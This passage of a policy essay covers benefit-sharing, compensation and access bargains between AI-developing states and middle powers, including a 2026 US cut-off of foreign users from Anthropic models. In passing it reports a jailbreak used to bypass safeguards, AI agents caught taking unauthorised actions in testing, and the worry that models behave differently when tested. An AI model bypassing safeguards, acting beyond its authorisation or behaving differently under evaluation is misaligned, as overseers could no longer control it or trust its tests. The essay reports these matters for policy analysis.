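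No treaty then in force clearly obliged Indonesia to share virus samples. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets countries control access to genetic resources on their territory. Fidler thinks the convention fits poorly because it protects resources that people conserve and cultivate, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. The United States argued that new international health regulations, in force from June 2007, required countries to share samples without conditions. Indonesia's account, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, says most developing countries supported its position.

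Withholding the samples cost Indonesia little money, but WHO could not properly track the virus or update vaccines without them. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine, but the dispute continued. In May the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and asked WHO to design a fairer system.

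Indonesia was still withholding samples that August, when WHO's David Heymann accused it of "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk" (CIDRAP News' *Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007)). *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, a Project Syndicate commentary, criticized Indonesia for sharing samples from only two of more than 135 people infected since 2005. Indonesians also bore the risk, since they would probably have been among the first to catch a pandemic strain.

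### What the influenza framework provides

In 2011, after four years of talks, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries are expected to share viruses with pandemic potential promptly. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that receives them must sign a binding contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or to reserve that much for WHO at an affordable price. It can make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

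Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratories also pay half the network's running costs, a share the framework set at $28 million a year. They have paid more than $200 million since 2012, and WHO has spent most of it on laboratories, surveillance and other preparation in poorer countries. In the contracts, the companies promise WHO more than 400 million doses of vaccine, enough for one dose each for about 5 per cent of the world's people. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the companies have not yet had to deliver the doses.

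The framework is the nearest precedent for paying countries that share a danger, and it provides money before a disaster happens. But it did not call on vaccine makers to take less risk, because they were not the source of the danger. Indonesia also had virus samples that vaccine makers needed. A country without AI developers could withhold data in its languages or reports of AI accidents, but developers can train powerful models without either, and hiding accidents would make AI more dangerous.

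### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments have since tried to extend the idea to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 calls for participating manufacturers to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex setting out how countries share pathogens and what companies owe in return.

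Negotiators missed their first deadline and agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, welcomed the extra year but insisted that standard contracts form the "legal backbone" of the system. In September governments were still discussing which pathogens to include, whether to leave out influenza, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). By mid-November they had made progress but not finished, and they now aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, home to many of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026.

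Love (*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, 2026) argues that access to samples is a weak basis for payment. Laboratories share samples widely, companies can find the same pathogen elsewhere, and tracing which sample led to which product may be impossible. He proposes that governments impose the obligation to pay when they authorise a product for sale, because the manufacturer needs their permission then.

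His argument suits AI better than Indonesia's method does. The European Union could charge developers a fee that rises with each model's danger and send part of it to poorer countries. Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer would lose little by leaving Kenya. The countries that most need compensation would therefore depend on richer ones to collect it.

### What the AI proposals offer

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits rely on the generosity or self-interest of developers and their governments. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares many of the options, grouping them by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money.

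| Proposal | Who pays | What they share | What recipients give | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (2019) | AI companies with extreme profits | Cash | Nothing | None |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | The United States and its allies | Gains from AI | Safety rules and limits on spreading dangerous AI | None |
| Options in Dennis and colleagues (2025) | Developer states and companies | Resources, access or cash | Anything from nothing to abstention | Two pledges of about $100 million each, to separate programmes |
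| UN Global Fund for AI (2025) | Voluntary donors | Grants for computing, data and skills | Progress towards agreed targets | None recorded on the UN's tracker |

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company might agree because the promise costs almost nothing at the time it is made. Suppose the clause takes a fifth of yearly profits above 1 per cent of world output (about $1.2 trillion). A company that made $2 trillion in profit would donate $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth. The example country's share would be $1 billion a year, which equals the price of a one-in-10,000 risk.

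That could be fair compensation if the risk were that small and the company were certain to succeed. But under the clause, the company would pay only if it succeeded, and it would pay the same amount whether it had been careful or lucky. The clause would make winning the race less profitable, but a company that kept four-fifths of a trillion-dollar profit would still want very much to win.

OpenAI came closest to adopting such a rule when it capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, of which its foundation then held about 26 per cent. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's dangers, but owes none of it to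 foreign governments.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) turned from companies to governments. His model was President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with nuclear power and later led to the kind of exchange in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would regulate AI at home, share its benefits and keep the most dangerous models from spreading to non-members. Recipients would receive the benefits mainly in return for accepting rules and staying out of the race. No government has adopted the plan, and the chip deals Washington has made since are sales with conditions attached.

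Dennis and colleagues consider a similar exchange, in which a developer state promises part of its future wealth to a country that gives up its own risky programme. If the promise were believable, losing the race would hurt that country less, so it would have less reason to cut corners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes shared technology as a way to attract states that are behind. Neither deal would slow the developer state unless that state also made a promise about safety.

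Existing programmes are far smaller. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI in developing countries, and a group including Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation announced about $100 million for Africa in 2023. Dennis and colleagues judged that no comprehensive scheme yet existed. At the end of 2025, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, still found no systematic mechanism.

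The most detailed plan is a UN aid proposal. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly for countries that lack even basic computing power, data and trained staff. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Technology companies could add 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions, which at the higher rate would raise $3 billion from $6 trillion of business. Donors would not have to make AI safer or pay more if a model were more dangerous.

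In New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the pledge, lists one milestone, the delivery of the report, and marks it complete. The report warns that several other funds have been announced with no clear source of money. In July, a UN-backed network of AI centres opened in Geneva with members from 19 countries and organisations. The network plans to offer training and wider use of shared computing and data, according to Fudan University, whose centre helped set it up.

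### Whether payment buys consent

In 1988 foreign companies offered Guinea-Bissau about $600 million, several times its yearly national income, to take their toxic waste. The government dropped the deal after an outcry. Critics of compensation for AI fear a similar bargain, in which poor countries accept a danger that rich ones would refuse. People may also resent being offered money. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss villagers whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when offered a yearly payment.

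Guinea-Bissau could refuse the waste, but no country can refuse its share of the risk from a model trained in California. A country that refused the money would face the same danger and have less to spend on hospitals. A contract could also let a government accept payment and keep its right to object. The greater worry is that a poor government would no longer want to object, because if the payments came from AI profits, it would share MGX's interest in fast growth and might vote for that interest at the UN.

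### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Atoms for Peace helped spread the knowledge it was meant to control. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing a powerful AI model could go wrong faster, since anyone with a copy can pass it on and its developer cannot recall it. Dennis and colleagues add that shared technology could bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to make racing worthwhile.

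A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let foreigners use it over the internet, which allows the developer to block dangerous requests. But the developer can also withdraw access, so a country whose hospitals had come to rely on the model would have less leverage than before. Such access is also of little use to people who are offline, and 63 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were offline in 2023. Cash avoids most of these problems, and it would not buy a poor country enough computing power to start a frontier programme.

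### Whether anyone can enforce the promise

Rich countries have a poor record with promises of this kind. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donors exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, COVAX planned to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. One reason was that India, home of its main supplier, restricted exports when its own people began dying in large numbers. WHO's influenza contracts could fail in the same way, because they bind the manufacturers and not the governments that could block exports.

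A promise to share the wealth from superintelligence would be weaker still. If one country gained the dominance that some leaders expect, nobody could make it pay. Holding shares in AI companies on behalf of poorer countries would give them property instead of a promise, but American law would govern shares in an American company. A state can also lose the use of assets it owns, as Russia did when Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022. Recipients would be safer if developers paid them in cash before each large training run. If a developer missed a payment, recipients would lose only that instalment and would know before the run began.

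## Reducing risk or securing access: the 2026 cut-off of foreign users

A country that relies on foreign AI can be harmed by the AI itself or by losing access to it. For eighteen days in June 2026, a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Nearly all allied governments asked Washington for access.

### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Brookings, foreign diplomats complained that this programme, Project Glasswing, initially admitted only American participants. Free Press Journal reported that in early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. Bloomberg's *Anthropic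 to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would also get the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

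The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

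On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it told the government who was taking part, and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". Unlike the order to Anthropic, the limit on GPT-5.6 applied to Americans as well.

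The Commerce Department lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. The government had obtained extra precautions in less than three weeks by stopping the company's sales. But it had legal authority over Anthropic that no US ally has, and its order did not stop the company from training new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that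 it undercuts global safety.

### What allied governments asked for

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026: *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). EU officials then negotiated with the White House over access, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

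The British government reportedly spent the weekend asking for an exemption. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to President Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated that they would probably relax the order for every country if they relaxed it at all, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

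Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France that week. President Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about AI's dangers but also a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). He looked for a way to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, and the leaders discussed such a scheme without publishing details. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not now build their own AI and diversify their suppliers.

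In the public statements reported that month, no allied government threatened a countermeasure or asked for a safer model instead of renewed access. Someone may have made a threat in private, but it would have had little time to work, because even a halt in chip deliveries would hardly have slowed an American developer in eighteen days.

Pressure inside the United States probably did more to end the order. More than 170 technology executives signed a letter against it, according to DW. Lawyers doubted that export law covered a model that foreigners use over the internet. Trump also softened his view of Anthropic after meeting its chief executive at the summit.

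The allies could ask for access and still care about safety. The order sorted users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to enforce it as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Japanese hospital lost it. Mythos also helps its users repair their own networks. But the allies could have asked for more than restored service, such as the early testing and jailbreak notices that Anthropic was promising Washington.

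### The case for bargaining over access

Leicht argues that middle powers should use their leverage to meet their own needs because AI may harm them in ways the United States can avoid. If AI replaces many workers, the money that paid their wages may go to American developers. Washington can tax those companies and help the unemployed, but most other governments cannot. He also expects criminals to use AI against rich populations whose governments have been slow to prepare. And he fears that countries may go to war if AI gives one of them a temporary military advantage.

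A government that used its leverage to slow frontier development would have less left for these problems. Leicht thinks that safety campaigners who ask for this sacrifice lose their influence at home. He acknowledges the argument that preventing human extinction is in every country's national interest, but says that nobody has got far in persuading governments of it. A serious accident could make them more receptive.

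In his separate roadmap for middle powers, Leicht adds a military reason. He expects that countries may need models close to the frontier to defend themselves against attackers using AI, at the same time as developer states begin to guard such models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country pursuing this strategy would need reliable access.

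### Chips for access

Forethought proposes a bargain to secure that access. The United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so the allies would keep supplying chips in return for frontier AI. Their companies would get it on the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's. Allies could strengthen their position by hosting data centres and buying shares in developers in exchange for guarantees. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

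Access is an easier demand than a halt in development by the target's test in the first section. Suppose Washington values keeping a model from its allies at $20 billion. A chip embargo that cost the United States $100 billion a year would outweigh that in about ten weeks, but would take three years to outweigh the $300 billion risky step. Developers would also support the demand because they want foreign customers.

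The threat to switch to China is the weakest part of the plan. Few in Washington would believe Taiwan would change sides, because China claims the island as its own territory. The United States could also use the foreign direct product rule to stop Dutch sales.

Forethought also worries that the United States might break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. Forethought suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. A nuclear-armed country would be very unlikely to agree to this while it was still strong enough to refuse. The switches might also make an accident or a war more likely, since a government could misread a technical failure as a betrayal.

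### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of guaranteed access depends on what a country could use instead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) builds four scenarios from the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

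In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the gap is large. Developers learn to stop competitors from copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and national security agencies restrict the best systems. Countries that supply something essential can use it as leverage to keep their access to those systems, while others risk being cut off. June's order was an early example of such restrictions, although according to Anthropic's evidence, the gap was then small for the task that alarmed Washington.

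If the gap is small, a country that loses an American model can switch to another without losing much, and a chips-for-access deal is worth less. Winter-Levy and his colleagues still consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every scenario. But neither of their variables measures how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Two countries in the same scenario could therefore need opposite policies if one expected frontier models to be safe and the other expected them to escape control.

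### Why access may not make a country safer

Access protects a country against some dangers. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software can fix them before criminals exploit them. But access would not protect the bank's customers from a pandemic that someone else created with AI, or from a model that escaped its developer's control.

Access deals may also speed up the race. Foreign customers bring developers revenue, and under Forethought's plan allies would add chips, data centres and investment. Washington may expect help in return. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race. A government that sought access on those terms would help speed up development that might endanger it.

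This creates a collective problem even if each country acts sensibly. In the previous section, the cost of added risk to a country of 50 million people was $10 trillion multiplied by the added probability of a catastrophe. Suppose access is worth $2 billion a year to that country, and its spending raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. The added risk costs it only $100 million a year, so it buys access. If 100 such countries do the same, the chance rises by one in 1,000, and each country bears a yearly cost of $10 billion for its $2 billion benefit. A country that gave up access alone would avoid only $100 million of that cost.

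But refusing access could also add competitors to the race, because countries that cannot rely on American models may build their own. By 2026, some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 such projects, according to Brookings. Few of them could reach the frontier, so the effect is probably small for now. If training became much cheaper, guaranteed access might discourage new competitors in the same way as an abstention payment.

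Forethought recognises several of these dangers. It warns that a world with more powerful countries could see more wars, more racing and wider use of AI in making biological weapons, and that alerting governments to superintelligence might bring it sooner. But it also argues that stronger middle powers could press the United States and China to slow down. Leicht similarly argues that middle powers might influence development once they have grown strong by pursuing their own interests. Both arguments hold only if governments keep some leverage for safety after securing access, and use it before developers take the most dangerous steps.

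### What Britain's testers receive and give

Access for government testers could serve both aims. If a government's experts examine a model before release, the government learns how to defend its own networks, and the developer learns about flaws it can still fix. Compliance is easy to check, and a government can justify the demand by national interest alone, which avoids Leicht's main objection.

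Britain's AI Security Institute has done this work longer than any other government body. Before release, developers let it use their models and try to defeat the safeguards. In return, the developers get expert testing and evidence they can show others. When Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards on 12 June, it named the institute among the testers who had together spent thousands of hours attacking them. The institute also funds research on keeping AI under control.

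Its findings can be unwelcome. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August it caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Otherwise, the public might have learned of this behaviour only if the companies chose to disclose it.

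Britain has no legal right to any of this access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations had received it. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the British testers before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to suit the Trump administration. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

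One omission may not mean a change of policy, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory. The EU has more legal power, but ENISA had to wait months before it began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, and still lacked the newer version.

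A coalition of chip suppliers could make the arrangement more reliable by asking for four weeks of access to each new frontier model before release, with the British institute testing on behalf of all the coalition's members. Developers would find this much easier to accept than a pause in training, and Anthropic has already made a similar promise to Washington. But four weeks before release may be too late if the developer has already used the model internally for months. And if the testers can't delay a launch, they can only warn people about what they find.

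### Incident notices and rules of behaviour

Prompt notice of incidents is another demand that serves both national and global interests. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for months, so it could not warn the public or look for similar attacks. Allies could ask Anthropic for the jailbreak notices it has promised Washington. Sending them to more governments would take the company almost no extra effort. Washington might object if a notice revealed a flaw that foreign spies could use, so the recipients would have to protect the information.

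Governments could also try to influence the written rules that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec. Forethought suggests that governments demand to see the rules for powerful AI used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Its eventual goal is for superintelligence to refuse any order to crush a middle power.

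Forethought itself doubts that the United States could make such a refusal permanent. It could retrain the model or build another without the rule. Besides checking the training, allies would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overrule the model. To make the promise binding, the United States would have to hand over political and military power to AI permanently.

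A written rule helps a country worried about loss of control only if the developer can make the model follow it, which is what such a country doubts. Testers can look for violations, but a model might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Demanding that the developer publish its rules and test whether the model follows them is therefore more useful than demanding particular wording.

### Canada, Britain and the hedging states

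At Davos in January 2026, before the cut-off, Carney said that middle powers must act together or become victims of the great powers. He said Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The following month Canada and Germany formed an alliance to develop technology under their own control. Canada later signed the Paris Call, but most of its AI diplomacy has concerned supply and independence.

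Testing plays a larger part in Britain's approach. Britain coordinates an international network of government AI institutes whose members include Japan, Kenya, Canada and the United States. The network develops shared methods for testing models, so a small country can use results it could not produce alone. In late 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which may have made it easier for Washington to stay. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, says that any national strategy relying on Britain's institute for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset.

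Other countries, such as Kazakhstan, hedge by dealing with both blocs. Singapore signed Pax Silica weeks after a state-backed programme there released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), African developers choose between American and Chinese models on the practical grounds of "affordability, access, and agency".

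Hedging is a good defence against a cut-off, especially when the alternative is an open model that no government can switch off, but it does less for safety. A country that can easily change suppliers can press them for lower prices, but if a developer refuses its safety demands, the country may simply buy from a rival that faces no such demands. It could avoid this by requiring the same tests of American and Chinese models before public agencies may buy either. Open models pose a further problem because users can remove their safeguards.

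The strategy may also stop working if AI becomes mainly a military technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power that sees AI as a decisive weapon will guard its best systems, even from third parties. A country that bought from both sides might then look too risky for either to trust.

### What national plans pay for

Governments usually say they want both safe AI and access to it, so their budgets are a better guide to their priorities than their statements. The table covers four national plans from 2024 and 2025. It compares the total each government announced with the amount for safety, security or governance, where the plan lists that amount separately.

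| Country | Total for AI | Safety, security or governance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion | About £240 million | 12% |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million | 2% |
| Brazil | R$23 billion | R$103 million | 0.4% |
| India | ₹104 billion | ₹0.2 billion | 0.2% |

Canada assigned 83 per cent of its money to computing power and India 44 per cent. Brazil assigned its largest share, 60 per cent, to supporting innovation in companies. Only the British and Canadian safety money goes mainly to institutes that study advanced AI. Indian and Brazilian safety money covers broader work, including fairness and regulation.

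The rule makes governments seem to care less about safety than they do, because a team of testers costs far less than a supercomputer. It also leaves out diplomacy, where Brazil has done more than its budget suggests by supporting talks on autonomous weapons. But all four governments made these plans before the cut-off, so they already preferred access when Washington gave them a new reason to.
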